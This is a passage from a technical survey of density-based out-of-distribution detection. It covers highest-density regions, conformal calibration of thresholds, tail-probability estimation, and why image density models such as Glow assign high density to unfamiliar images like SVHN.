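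A minimum-volume set avoids the problem because it is defined as a region with the smallest volume among all those that hold probability at least 1 − α. In the histogram example, the first bar plus any half of the second is such a set, so there are infinitely many. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets* (Scott and Nowak, 2006) uses the result that every minimum-volume set contains all the points with density above f_α and none with density below it. These sets can therefore differ only in which points with density exactly f_α they include. If those points have zero volume, the HDR is the unique minimum-volume set, apart from differences of zero volume.

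Scott and Nowak recommend fixing the probability instead of the density level. Density depends on units, so if someone converted the two-peak data from metres to millimetres, a test that kept the threshold of 0.029 would flag everything. The minimum-volume set with 95% of the probability would still cover the same physical lengths, but stretching the coordinates unevenly can change which region is smallest.

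### The best test if OOD inputs are uniform

If OOD inputs are spread uniformly over a bounded region S that contains all the ordinary data, the smallest region is also the best one for detection. A test that accepts inputs in R misses an OOD input with probability vol(R)/vol(S), the share of S that it accepts. Among tests that accept the same share of ordinary data, the HDR test misses the fewest of these OOD inputs, because its acceptance region is the smallest, as proved above.

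The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem about tests between two known distributions, leads to the same conclusion. If OOD inputs have density g, the test with the highest detection rate at a given false-alarm rate flags the points where

g(x)/f(x)

exceeds a constant. A uniform g is the same everywhere, so the ratio is high exactly where f is low. A larger S only divides g by a constant and leaves the best test unchanged. For example, suppose ordinary data follow the standard normal distribution and OOD inputs are uniform between −10 and 10. The HDR test detects 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%, whereas a test that flags everything above 1.645 has the same false-alarm rate but detects only 42%.

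Low density alone therefore identifies the best points to flag only if g is constant. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, find that most work on the subject implicitly assumes this. They warn that level-set methods can perform arbitrarily poorly when novel inputs are far from uniform and overlap substantially with ordinary ones. Suppose the OOD inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, while ordinary data are still standard normal. The HDR test detects practically none of the OOD inputs, because they all lie where the ordinary density is highest. The best test with a 5% false-alarm rate flags the values between −0.063 and 0.063, the seemingly absurd region in the last row of the earlier table, and detects 47% of the OOD inputs.

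The uniform assumption is very unrealistic for images. An image drawn uniformly from all possible pixel values has an independent random colour at every pixel, so it looks like the static on an untuned television. An HDR test with the true density would be the best possible detector of static, but this does not guarantee that it will detect pictures of house numbers, clothing or faces, which look nothing like static.

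Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, make the assumption explicit. They measure the density of ordinary data relative to a known reference distribution, which need not be uniform, and emphasize that the choice of reference is part of the definition of an anomaly. Many popular methods, including mixtures of normal distributions and nearest-neighbour density estimates, use a uniform reference without stating it. A uniform reference may seem reasonable without further knowledge, Steinwart and colleagues say, but it can be a poor choice when something is known about likely anomalies.

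Scott and Blanchard describe a way to do without a reference distribution by using unlabelled data. Suppose a fraction π of an unlabelled collection consists of OOD inputs with density g, and the rest are ordinary. The density of the collection, divided by the density of ordinary data, is

(1 − π) + π · g(x)/f(x).

This ratio ranks points in the same order as g/f for any π above zero, so one can find the best test without knowing g or π. In the example with standard deviation 0.1 and π = 10%, the ratio is 1.9 at 0 and 0.9 at 2, and the excess of points near 0 shows where the OOD inputs are. The method needs a collection that already contains OOD inputs, and its error bound grows in proportion to 1/π, so the method is harder to apply when OOD inputs are rare.

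### Estimating the region from data

In practice f is unknown, so statisticians usually estimate it from n samples and take the HDR of the estimate. In *Asymptotics and Optimal Bandwidth Selection for Highest Density Region Estimation*, Samworth and Wand (2010) study the one-dimensional case and measure the error as the probability that a new observation lies in the true region or the estimated one, but not both. When a kernel density estimate with a well-chosen bandwidth is used for a smooth density, the expected error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), so halving it takes about 5.7 times as much data.

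The density estimate with the smallest overall error does not necessarily give the best region. In one of Samworth and Wand's examples, the density has a sharp spike well inside the HDR. Reproducing the spike requires narrow bumps, which make the rest of the estimate rough. Much wider bumps blur the spike but locate the region's boundary better. Only the boundary matters for the test, since points in the spike are far above the threshold either way.

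The error in an estimated region also depends on how steeply the density crosses the threshold. In the two-peak example, overestimating the density by 10% near a boundary, with the threshold held fixed, moves that boundary by only about 0.05. If the density were almost flat there, the same error could move a large part of the space across the threshold. Theorems on convergence rates often assume a limit on how much volume has a density close to the threshold, a condition that Steinwart and colleagues trace to a 1995 paper by Polonik.

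Polonik also established convergence rates for minimum-volume sets in 1997, under smoothness assumptions on the density. Scott and Nowak later derived finite-sample guarantees. They define the error as the excess volume of the estimated set plus any shortfall in its probability. For bounded densities on a d-dimensional cube, if the true set has a reasonably smooth boundary, the best achievable error with n samples shrinks like n^(−1/d). Their decision-tree method attains this rate up to a logarithmic factor.

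At that rate, halving the error takes 2 to the power d times as much data, which is 4 times in two dimensions, about 1,000 times in ten, and about 10 to the power 925 times for an image of 3,072 numbers. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, n to the power −1/d is 0.996, compared with 1 for a single image. If the density varies with only d′ of the coordinates, the rate improves to n to the power −1/d′, and Scott and Nowak's method achieves it without knowing which coordinates matter. However, nearly every pixel of a photograph affects its density. These are worst-case rates for a broad class of distributions, so a neural network suited to photographs may do much better, but the theorems do not guarantee it.

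The problem is easier if one looks only for simple shapes. Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions*, describe the general problem as statistically intractable and aim instead to do nearly as well as the best ball. The number of samples they need grows only with the square of d. Computation is still difficult, because finding the smallest ball that covers a given share of a set of points is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. Their efficient algorithm returns an ellipsoid that is wider than the best ball by a factor of roughly 1 + d^(−1/3), on average over all directions. If constants are ignored, that is about 7% for 3,072 dimensions, but enlarging a region by 7% in every direction multiplies its volume by about 10^90. The best ball may also be far larger than the true HDR, which can have any shape.

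It is also hard to check how close an estimated region is to the true one. Steinwart and colleagues know of no method that uses test samples to estimate, with guaranteed accuracy, the volume on which the two regions disagree, and they strongly believe that none can exist. One can still compare two candidate regions at a chosen density level ρ by their excess mass,

P(A) − ρ · vol(A),

which is highest for the true level set. In the two-peak example with ρ = 0.029, it is 0.72 for the HDR and 0.62 for the equal-tailed interval. Test data give an estimate of P(A), and the volume does not depend on f.

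Steinwart and colleagues show that maximizing the excess mass is equivalent to training a classifier, with suitable weights, to separate real data from artificial samples drawn from the reference distribution. In two dimensions this is a practical way to find the region. With images and a uniform reference, the artificial samples would be random noise, and a classifier could separate them from photographs without learning which photographs are unusual.

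Measuring how much probability a region holds is much easier, since held-out ordinary data are enough in any number of dimensions. But a region with the right probability can still be the wrong region. Suppose a single normal distribution is fitted to the two-peak data. The fitted density is highest at 0 and falls on both sides, so the region above any density threshold is an interval centred at 0. Setting the threshold so that the region holds 95% of the real data gives the interval from −5.64 to 5.64. The false-alarm rate is then 5%, but the test accepts every point in the gap between the peaks, including 0.

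## Setting the threshold from a quantile of sampled densities

The HDR test needs a number for the threshold f_α. Finding it directly from the definition means integrating the density over the region R(c) for different values of c. Numerical integration works in one or two dimensions. For an image of 3,072 numbers, a grid with only ten values per dimension would have 10 to the power 3,072 points. O'Neill notes that Hyndman's 1996 paper, *Computing and Graphing Highest Density Regions*, also describes a way to estimate the threshold from random draws. It takes four steps:

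1. Draw N points from the distribution with density f.
2. Compute f at each point.
3. Sort the N density values and take their α-quantile as the threshold. With N = 5,000 and α = 0.05, this is the 250th smallest value.
4. Flag a new input if its density is below the threshold.

This works because f(X), the density at a random draw X, is a single random number, however many dimensions X has. The draw falls in R(c) exactly when f(X) is at least c, so

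P(X ∈ R(c)) = P(f(X) ≥ c).

If f(X) has a continuous distribution, f_α is the α-quantile of f(X). *Generalized Prediction Intervals for Arbitrary Distributed High-Dimensional Data* (2008) derives the threshold in this form, as F⁻¹(α), where F is the cumulative distribution function of f(X). Estimating the quantile from samples of X requires no explicit integration, because the samples fall in each part of the space in proportion to its probability.

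The standard error of the probability outside the estimated region depends on the number of draws, not on the dimension of the data. With 5,000 draws, it is √(0.05 × 0.95/5,000), or 0.3 percentage points. The R function that Hyndman documents in *Highest Density Regions* uses 5,000 draws by default. The function that Scrucca documents in *Highest Density Region (HDR) Levels* takes only density values and the desired probabilities, not the points themselves.

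The same test in terms of surprisal flags inputs above the (1 − α)-quantile of the sampled surprisals. Equivalently, one can compute the tail probability

p(x) = P(S ≥ s(x)) = P(f(X) ≤ f(x)),

where S is the surprisal of a random draw, and flag x if p(x) ≤ α. For the standard normal distribution and α = 0.05, the surprisal threshold is 2.84 nats. An input at x = 3 has a surprisal of 5.42 nats and a tail probability of 0.0027, so the test flags it.

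Some authors use the word "typicality" for this one-sided test. *P-values for classification* (2008) calls p(x) a typicality index, and Araz and Spannowsky (2025), in *Another Fit Bites the Dust*, call the set of accepted inputs a typicality region. Under both definitions, the point of highest density is the most typical. The two-sided typicality test, by contrast, can also flag an input for unusually high density.

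### Model samples, training data or a calibration set

In practice f is the density of a fitted model, and the points in step 1 can come either from the model or from real data. This choice affects the false-alarm rate unless the model matches the data distribution exactly, in which case the results differ only by sampling error.

Suppose the model is a standard normal distribution, but ordinary data follow Student's t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom (t(4)), which has the same centre and heavier tails. The 5% threshold estimated from model samples is at ±1.96, and the test flags 12% of ordinary data instead of 5%. With α = 0.01, it flags 6% instead of 1%. If the model is t(4) and the data are normal, the 5% threshold is at ±2.78. The test then flags only 0.55% of ordinary data, and it misses OOD inputs that a correctly placed threshold would catch.

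Training data are real, but the model was fitted to them. If a 50-dimensional normal distribution with a full covariance matrix is fitted to 100 points drawn from a normal distribution, the average surprisal of those points is about 27 nats lower than that of new points from the same source. A threshold that flags 5% of the training points then flags about 96% of the new ones. For this reason, Nalisnick and colleagues used held-out data when they set thresholds for batches with a bootstrap method.

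A calibration set consists of ordinary data that was not used to train the model. In the example with a normal model and t(4) data, a large calibration set puts the threshold at 2.78 and the false-alarm rate at 5%, as intended. The accepted region is now the 95% HDR of the real data, because both densities fall steadily with distance from zero. It is no longer the model's 95% HDR, since it holds 99.4% of the model's probability.

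| Source of the points | What equals α | Effect of a wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Model samples | Share of the model's own samples flagged | False-alarm rate can be far above or below α |
| Training data | Share of the training data flagged | Overfitting raises the false-alarm rate above α |
| Calibration set | Expected share of new ordinary inputs flagged | False-alarm rate stays near α, but the region may be the wrong one |

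### P-values from ranks

With a calibration set, one can guarantee the false-alarm rate without assuming anything about the model. The method belongs to conformal prediction, a family of techniques that compare a new case with held-out cases by rank. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study it for outlier detection with any score. If the score is surprisal and the calibration set has n inputs with surprisals s₁, …, s_n, the p-value of a new input x is

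p(x) = (1 + number of s_i that are at least s(x)) / (n + 1).

The test flags x if its p-value p(x) ≤ α. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, it flags x if at most 49 calibration surprisals are at least as large as x's.

The guarantee rests on exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration inputs and the new input would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. If x is ordinary and there are no ties, its surprisal is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 surprisals. With 19 calibration inputs, for example, x has the largest of the 20 surprisals with probability 1/20. Its p-value is then 1/20, and this is the only case in which the 5% test flags it. In general,

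P(p(x) ≤ α) = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For n = 1,000 the probability is 50/1,001, or 4.995%, which illustrates the remark in *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) that control of the false-alarm rate is almost exact. The 1 in the numerator counts the new input itself. Without it, an input beyond all the calibration data would have a p-value of zero, however small the calibration set. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a test at the 5% level needs at least 19 calibration inputs to flag anything, and one at the 1% level needs 99.

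The argument requires the model to be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration set, but it does not depend on the dimension of the data or the accuracy of the density. In *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) meet this requirement by fitting a model on one part of the data and computing surprisals on the other. They want to build prediction sets for a model's outputs, but the calibration step is the same. For models without a usable density, they draw samples, group them into clusters and fit a mixture of normal distributions, then use the mixture's density as the score. Because the argument works for any fixed score, this substitution does not reduce coverage, although a poor density estimate makes the prediction sets larger than necessary.

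The guarantee also requires new ordinary inputs to come from the same distribution as the calibration set. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) applies the same p-value to a detector of computer-generated chest X-rays, using 3,000 genuine images from one collection for calibration. The guarantee covers genuine images from that collection, but not those from other clinics or those whose distribution has shifted through later processing. A density test has the same limitation, since a new scanner could raise the surprisal of every healthy patient's image.

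Even without any distribution shift, the false-alarm rate is an average over all ordinary inputs and can differ between groups. Araz and Spannowsky tested this on particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. They described each collision by five measured quantities, estimated the density with a normalizing flow, and set the threshold using 500 calibration events. At the 90% level, the region contained more than 90% of the events with mid-range momentum and less than 90% of those with the highest momentum, though few events were in the highest range. Some imbalance of this kind is inherent in a density test, because rare kinds of ordinary input tend to have low density and so are falsely flagged more often.

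### No guarantee of detection

The rank argument does not guarantee that the test will detect OOD inputs. If the score were a random number drawn afresh for every input, the p-values would still be valid, but the test would flag 5% of inputs whether they were ordinary or OOD. If the score ranked OOD inputs as less surprising than ordinary ones, the detection rate would be lower than the false-alarm rate.

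Araz and Spannowsky stress that conformal calibration does not improve a poorly trained model. In a separate experiment, they calibrated autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct their inputs, on ordinary jets of particles and used the reconstruction error as the score. The false-alarm rate was close to its target for all three networks. At the 5% level, the network they examined most closely detected about 75% of the jets from certain decays that produce electrons or muons, which ordinary jets rarely contain. It detected far fewer of the jets from Higgs bosons decaying to gluons. The calibration was equally good in both cases, so the difference came from how well the score separated each signal from ordinary jets. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) notes more generally that controlling false alarms often results in low power, which here means a low detection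 rate.

A fixed false-alarm rate can also leave a user with mostly false alarms, as in the earlier example with 100 OOD inputs among 100,000. Bates and colleagues address this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. They prove that the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs is then at most q. Their proof has to account for dependence between the p-values, which are all computed from the same calibration set.

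The procedure needs a large calibration set when OOD inputs are rare. With m = 100,000 and q = 10%, it can flag 100 inputs only if all of their p-values are at most 0.0001. Since no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), this takes at least 9,999 calibration inputs.

Other ways of combining conformal p-values can fail. Fisher's combination test multiplies the p-values of a batch to decide whether the batch contains any outliers. It assumes that the p-values are independent, but an unlucky calibration set makes many of them too small at once, and multiplying them compounds the error. Bates and colleagues show that if the batch is three times as large as the calibration set and both are large, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5%.

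### Sampling error in the threshold

The guarantee for a single input holds on average over calibration sets, but a user normally has only one set. If that set happens to contain few surprising inputs, the surprisal threshold will be too low, and the false-alarm rate will stay too high for as long as the user keeps that threshold.

Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the realised rate. If the surprisals vary continuously and ℓ = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋, the rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, whatever the distribution of the data. For n = 1,000 and α = 0.05 this is Beta(50, 951), which has a mean of 4.995% and a standard deviation of

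√(0.04995 × 0.95005/1,002) ≈ 0.0069,

or about 0.7 percentage points. About 95% of calibration sets of this size give a false-alarm rate between 3.7% and 6.4%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance as α(1 − α)/(n + 2), which leads to the same figure.

| Calibration inputs | Standard deviation at α = 5% | Standard deviation at α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 points | 1.0 point |
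| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 0.1 points |

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends 1,000 calibration points as sufficient for most purposes. That is reasonable at the 5% level, but at the 1% level the standard deviation of the actual false-positive rate is almost a third of the nominal rate. Bates and colleagues find that even with 1,600 points, the actual rate could quite possibly be above 1.5% when the nominal rate is 1%.

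A user who needs more assurance can use the larger, adjusted p-values of Bates and colleagues, which are valid at every threshold simultaneously for at least a chosen share of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a share of 90%, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. The test then flags fewer inputs, so its detection rate also falls.

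### Tail probabilities from an imperfect model

A test can have the correct false-alarm rate and still flag the wrong inputs. Hyndman and Frazier study when a wrong model still gives the right tail probabilities for individual observations. They take a data set that may contain anomalies, compute the surprisals under an assumed density, and estimate each observation's tail probability as the share of all n surprisals at least as large as its own. This amounts to Hyndman's 1996 algorithm with the observations as the draws.

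Their condition concerns the order of the surprisals in the upper tail. Let S̃ be an observation's surprisal under the assumed model and S its surprisal under the true density. There must be a level s* and a strictly increasing function h such that S = h(S̃) whenever S̃ ≥ s*, and S ≤ h(s*) whenever S̃ < s*. The model's probabilities for rare observations can be badly wrong, provided that it identifies those observations and ranks them correctly.

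The normal and t(4) distributions with the same centre satisfy the condition, since both assign higher surprisals to points further from the centre. A symmetric model may not satisfy it if the data are skewed, and a model with one peak may not if the data have two. Hyndman and Frazier suggest computing the surprisals under two or more plausible models and comparing which observations have the largest values. If the lists largely agree, the ranking probably does not depend on the choice of model, although the models could still share an error.

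When the condition holds, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the sampling error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated tail probabilities of all observations above s* are within

ε = √(log(2/δ)/(2n))

of the true ones. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.043. An estimate of 0.01 is then compatible with any true value from 0 to 0.053, so the bound is of little use for a 1% test. Reducing ε to 0.005 would take about 74,000 observations.

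The bound is loose because it covers every threshold at once. At a single tail probability α, the estimate has a relative standard error of about 1/√(nα), where nα is the expected number of observations beyond the threshold. Hyndman and Frazier suggest an nα of at least 10, which gives a relative standard error of about 30%. This requires at least 200 observations for α = 0.05, 1,000 for α = 0.01 and 10,000 for α = 0.001.

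For smaller samples they fit a curve to the tail. Extreme value theory shows that, under fairly mild conditions, the amounts by which a random quantity exceeds a high level u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). Hyndman and Frazier set u so that a share β of the surprisals, usually 10%, lies above it. They estimate a scale ω and a shape ξ from the excesses and compute

p(x) = β · [1 + ξ(s(x) − u)/ω]^(−1/ξ),

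which becomes β · exp(−(s(x) − u)/ω) when ξ = 0. For standard normal data, u is 2.27 nats and the average excess is 0.84. Using 0.84 as ω with ξ = 0, an input with a surprisal of 6 nats gets a tail probability of 0.0012. The true value is 0.0014, so a sample of 1,000 would contain only one or two observations that extreme, too few for a reliable count.

The fit uses all nβ observations above u, and Hyndman and Frazier suggest at least 50 of them. In simulations with a two-dimensional gamma distribution, which is skewed, a nominal 1% test had a false-alarm rate of 1.3% with 10 such observations and within 0.1 percentage points of 1% with 50 or more. Assuming t(4) tails worked almost as well as knowing the true distribution, while assuming normal tails was noticeably worse even in large samples. Hyndman and Frazier conclude that it is safer to assume tails that are too heavy than too light.

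They also drew 1,000 observations from each of the normal, t(4) and t(1) distributions (t(1) has extremely heavy tails) and computed surprisals under a normal and a t(4) model. Probabilities taken directly from a wrong model were far from the truth, and for t(1) data both models gave probabilities that were far too small. The counted and GPD estimates were close to the truth in every case. Each model had the same centre and symmetry as the data distribution, so the surprisals always ranked the observations correctly.

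The two-peak distribution is a better test of whether the method finds anomalies away from the outer tails. Hyndman and Frazier drew 990 observations from it and added 10 anomalies in the gap between the peaks, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. They repeated this 500 times with α = 0.01 and compared the surprisal methods with two standard alternatives, the local outlier factor and the Hampel identifier. The local outlier factor compares the density around each observation with the density around its nearest neighbours (50 in this experiment). The Hampel identifier measures distance from the median.

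| Method | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hampel identifier | 0% | 0% |
| Local outlier factor | 51.4% | 0.5% |
| Counting surprisals under the fitted mixture | 87.4% | 0.1% |
| Counting surprisals under the true mixture | 88.1% | 0.1% |
| GPD tail under the fitted mixture | 95.9% | 0.3% |
| GPD tail under the true mixture | 96.4% | 0.3% |

The Hampel identifier finds nothing because the anomalies lie near the median, and it flags only values far from the median. The local outlier factor depends heavily on the number of neighbours. With only 5 or 10, it finds almost none of the anomalies, since they are one another's nearest neighbours and look like a small cluster. Counting surprisals can flag only about 10 of 1,000 observations at the 1% level, and some of those are extreme values on the outer sides of the peaks. The GPD estimates do not limit the number of observations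 flagged in this way.

The fitted mixture did almost as well as the true one, even though the fit included the anomalies. But the fitted model had the correct number of components, two, and the anomalies lay where the true density is very low. A single normal distribution would have had its peak near 0 and ranked the observations wrongly, and neither way of estimating tail probabilities could have corrected that ranking. Counting would still have flagged exactly 10 observations, because it flags a fixed share of the data under any model.

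Hyndman and Frazier applied the method to 2,097 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, using each eruption's duration and the wait until the next one. Long waits normally follow long eruptions. The GPD estimates flagged 12 eruptions at the 1% level, and counting flagged the same 12 plus 8 more. Several of the flagged eruptions combined an ordinary duration with an ordinary wait that rarely follows it, such as an eruption of about three minutes and a wait of about an hour. In French mortality records from 1816 to 1999, the method flagged years of war, cholera and influenza. Hyndman and Frazier kept a flagged year only if at least three age groups of the same sex were anomalous. Neither dataset has labels for every true anomaly, so these results don't give detection rates.

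These examples have one or two dimensions, so a plot of the data would reveal a missing peak. Hyndman and Frazier rely on such exploratory checks to catch gross errors in the model. Nobody can inspect a density over 3,072 dimensions this way, and the ranking can be badly wrong there, as suggested by the low surprisals that models trained on images of animals and vehicles give to images of house numbers.

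### Coverage plots

A coverage plot checks whether a model's HDRs contain the share of data that the model predicts. In *Converting High-Dimensional Regression to High-Dimensional Conditional Density Estimation*, Izbicki and Lee (2017) find the HDR that holds each share of the model's probability from 0 to 100%, then measure the share of held-out data that falls inside it. They plot the observed share against the predicted share, with a 95% interval for sampling error. If the model is correct, the points lie close to the diagonal.

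A held-out input's tail probability under the model determines which regions contain it, so there is no need to construct the regions. To estimate these probabilities, one can draw a single set of samples from the model and, for each held-out input, compute the share of samples whose density is no higher than the input's. These shares give the whole curve. *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (2023) describes a similar shortcut for densities fitted to unknown parameters.

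The mismatched normal and t(4) distributions show the two basic kinds of error.

| Probability the model claims | Normal model, t(4) data | t(4) model, normal data |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 54% |
| 80% | 73% | 87% |
| 95% | 88% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 94% | Over 99.9% |

*Isolated pulsar population synthesis with simulation-based inference* (2023) explains that a curve below the diagonal means the regions are too narrow. Such a model is overconfident, and an HDR test with a threshold set from its samples raises too many false alarms. A curve above the diagonal means the regions are too wide. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) calls an estimator conservative if its regions hold at least the claimed probability at every level. Scientists often prefer regions that are too wide when they estimate a physical quantity, but in OOD detection a wider region accepts more OOD inputs.

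The plot tests the model only if the thresholds come from the model and the held-out data come from a real source. If the thresholds come from a calibration set and are checked on further ordinary data, the curve follows the diagonal for any model, apart from sampling error. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out that this error comes from both the calibration set and the test set. With 1,000 inputs in each, the observed share at the 95% level has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, compared with 0.7 from the calibration set alone.

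Araz and Spannowsky set the thresholds with 500 real collisions and checked them on 20,000 collisions generated by the normalizing flow. The curve was close to the diagonal, which they took as confirmation that the calibration had worked, regardless of the flow's accuracy. But the conformal guarantee applies to real collisions, and generated ones would follow the diagonal only if their surprisals were distributed like those of real ones. The result is therefore better evidence that the flow is accurate than that the calibration worked.

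*Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* warns that a perfect curve does not prove that the density is correct. Suppose ordinary data are the absolute values of draws from a standard normal distribution, and the model is the standard normal itself. The model's 95% HDR runs from −1.96 to 1.96 and contains exactly 95% of the data, and the match is also exact at every other level. Yet the test accepts an input of −1, even though ordinary data are never negative.

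## Why image models give unfamiliar images a high density

In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found that a density model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave a higher density to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those it was trained on, the opposite of what one would expect. They trained one small Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST, then scored several kinds of image with each. The table gives average surprisals in bits per dimension, so a lower number means a higher density.

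| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Held-out images from the same set | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Unfamiliar images (SVHN or MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| A single shade (grey or black) | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random pixel values | 15.773 | 8.686 |

SVHN images have a higher average log-density than held-out CIFAR-10 images, by 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 2,290 nats for a whole image. Overfitting cannot explain this gap, since training and held-out images differ by less than 0.1 bits per dimension. A few odd images did not cause it either, because the whole histogram of SVHN densities is shifted upwards.

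PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same reversal on both pairs of image sets. So did RealNVP, an earlier normalizing flow similar in design to Glow. A Glow trained on CelebA gave SVHN a higher density than CelebA, and one trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, gave SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 higher densities than ImageNet. The reversal appeared throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. Averaging the densities of five Glows made almost no difference. Choi and colleagues independently reported the same result for CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

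The reversal disappears when the training set and the unfamiliar set swap roles. A Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 images a lower density than SVHN images, and a Glow trained on MNIST gave FashionMNIST images a lower density than MNIST images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) measured the AUROC of a density test in both directions in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*.

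| Ordinary data / OOD data | RealNVP | Glow |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.060 | 0.055 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.108 | 0.133 |
| MNIST / FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.560 | 0.529 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.691 |

### The effect on the HDR test

With an AUROC of 0.055, a 5% HDR test cannot do much better than flagging images at random. Any SVHN image it flags must have a higher surprisal than 95% of CIFAR-10 images, so that image ranks correctly in at least 95% of its pairings. The test can therefore flag at most 0.055/0.95, or 5.8%, of SVHN images. Calibration cannot raise this limit because it does not change the ranking.

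The plain grey image has a far higher density than ordinary photographs, so the test accepts it even at thresholds that reject most of CIFAR-10. The test does flag images of random pixel values, the one kind of OOD input for which the HDR test is optimal. It also works almost perfectly for a model trained on SVHN, so someone who tried only that case would conclude that the method was sound.

### Pixel variance

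Nalisnick and colleagues first looked for the cause in the two terms of a flow's log density. SVHN images had a slightly lower log density of z than CIFAR-10 images but a much higher log determinant. To test whether the determinant caused the reversal, they built a version of Glow in which it is the same for every image, but the reversal persisted.

This constant-volume Glow is simple enough to analyse. Suppose both image sets have the same mean image x₀. Expanding the log density to second order around x₀ gives

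E_OOD[log p(x)] − E_ordinary[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{∇² log p(x₀) · (Σ_OOD − Σ_ordinary)},

where each Σ is the covariance matrix of a set's pixels, ∇² is the matrix of second derivatives and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the density falls away from x₀ in every direction, images that stray less from x₀ have a higher density on average. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN the right-hand side becomes

(1/2σ²) · (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²).

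The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's pixel variance exceeds SVHN's in each colour channel, summed over the 1,024 pixels. The α's depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of z. Since squares cannot be negative, the formula predicts a higher average density for SVHN whatever the weights are. Nalisnick and colleagues summarize this by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

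Two observations support this account. Under the model trained on ImageNet, density rises as a set's pixel variance falls, from ImageNet, which has the highest variance, to SVHN, which has the lowest. Density also rose for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN when Nalisnick and colleagues reduced the variance of the images by moving their pixels towards mid-grey.

However, the derivation applies only near x₀ and only to the constant-volume model. It also treats the pixels as uncorrelated, although neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar colours.

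### Local pixel correlations

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that these correlations are what flows mainly learn. They studied coupling layers, the building blocks of RealNVP and Glow. A coupling layer divides the pixels into two groups, a and b. It leaves a unchanged and replaces b with

b′ = (b + t(a)) · exp(s(a)),

where neural networks compute the shift t and the scale s from a. The layer adds the sum of the s values to the log determinant, so a larger s raises the density. But a larger s also magnifies b′, and large values of z have a low density under the standard normal distribution. The layer can afford a large s only if t(a) nearly cancels b, which means that −t(a) must be an accurate prediction of the pixels in b.

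A rough calculation for one pixel shows how prediction error affects the log density. If the typical error is r and s is constant, the pixel contributes s − ½r²e^(2s) to the expected log density, apart from a constant. This contribution is largest when s = −log r, where it equals −log r − ½. Halving the error therefore adds log 2, or one bit. By this estimate, the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between SVHN and CIFAR-10 corresponds to errors about half as large on SVHN.

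Many coupling layers split the pixels in a checkerboard pattern and predict each pixel in one half from its neighbours in the other. This requires little knowledge of what the image shows. The networks in a RealNVP trained only on FashionMNIST still predicted pixels in MNIST digits well. The scales were largest in areas of uniform colour, where a pixel's neighbours almost determine its value. Simple images, such as those in SVHN, often have large areas like this.

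Predictions were accurate even when neighbouring pixels were unavailable. Kirichenko and colleagues built a three-layer flow that alternates between transforming the bottom half of the image using the top half and doing the reverse. The first layer predicted the bottom half of a digit poorly, but the next two layers predicted their halves almost perfectly. Because a network trained on clothing could not work out one half of a digit from the other, Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the first layer encodes information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer recovers it. They call this co-adaptation.

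They then made both shortcuts harder to use. One method was to add a bottleneck, a narrow layer in the networks that compute s and t. RealNVP gave MNIST a higher density than FashionMNIST without the bottleneck, but gave FashionMNIST a much higher density when the bottleneck had 50 or 10 numbers. For a model trained on CelebA, a bottleneck reduced SVHN's advantage but did not eliminate it. A different arrangement of the pixel groups, which forces information to pass through several layers before it can be reused, had similar effects. These experiments are good evidence that the shortcuts contribute to the reversal, though the shortcuts evidently do not explain all of it on colour photographs.

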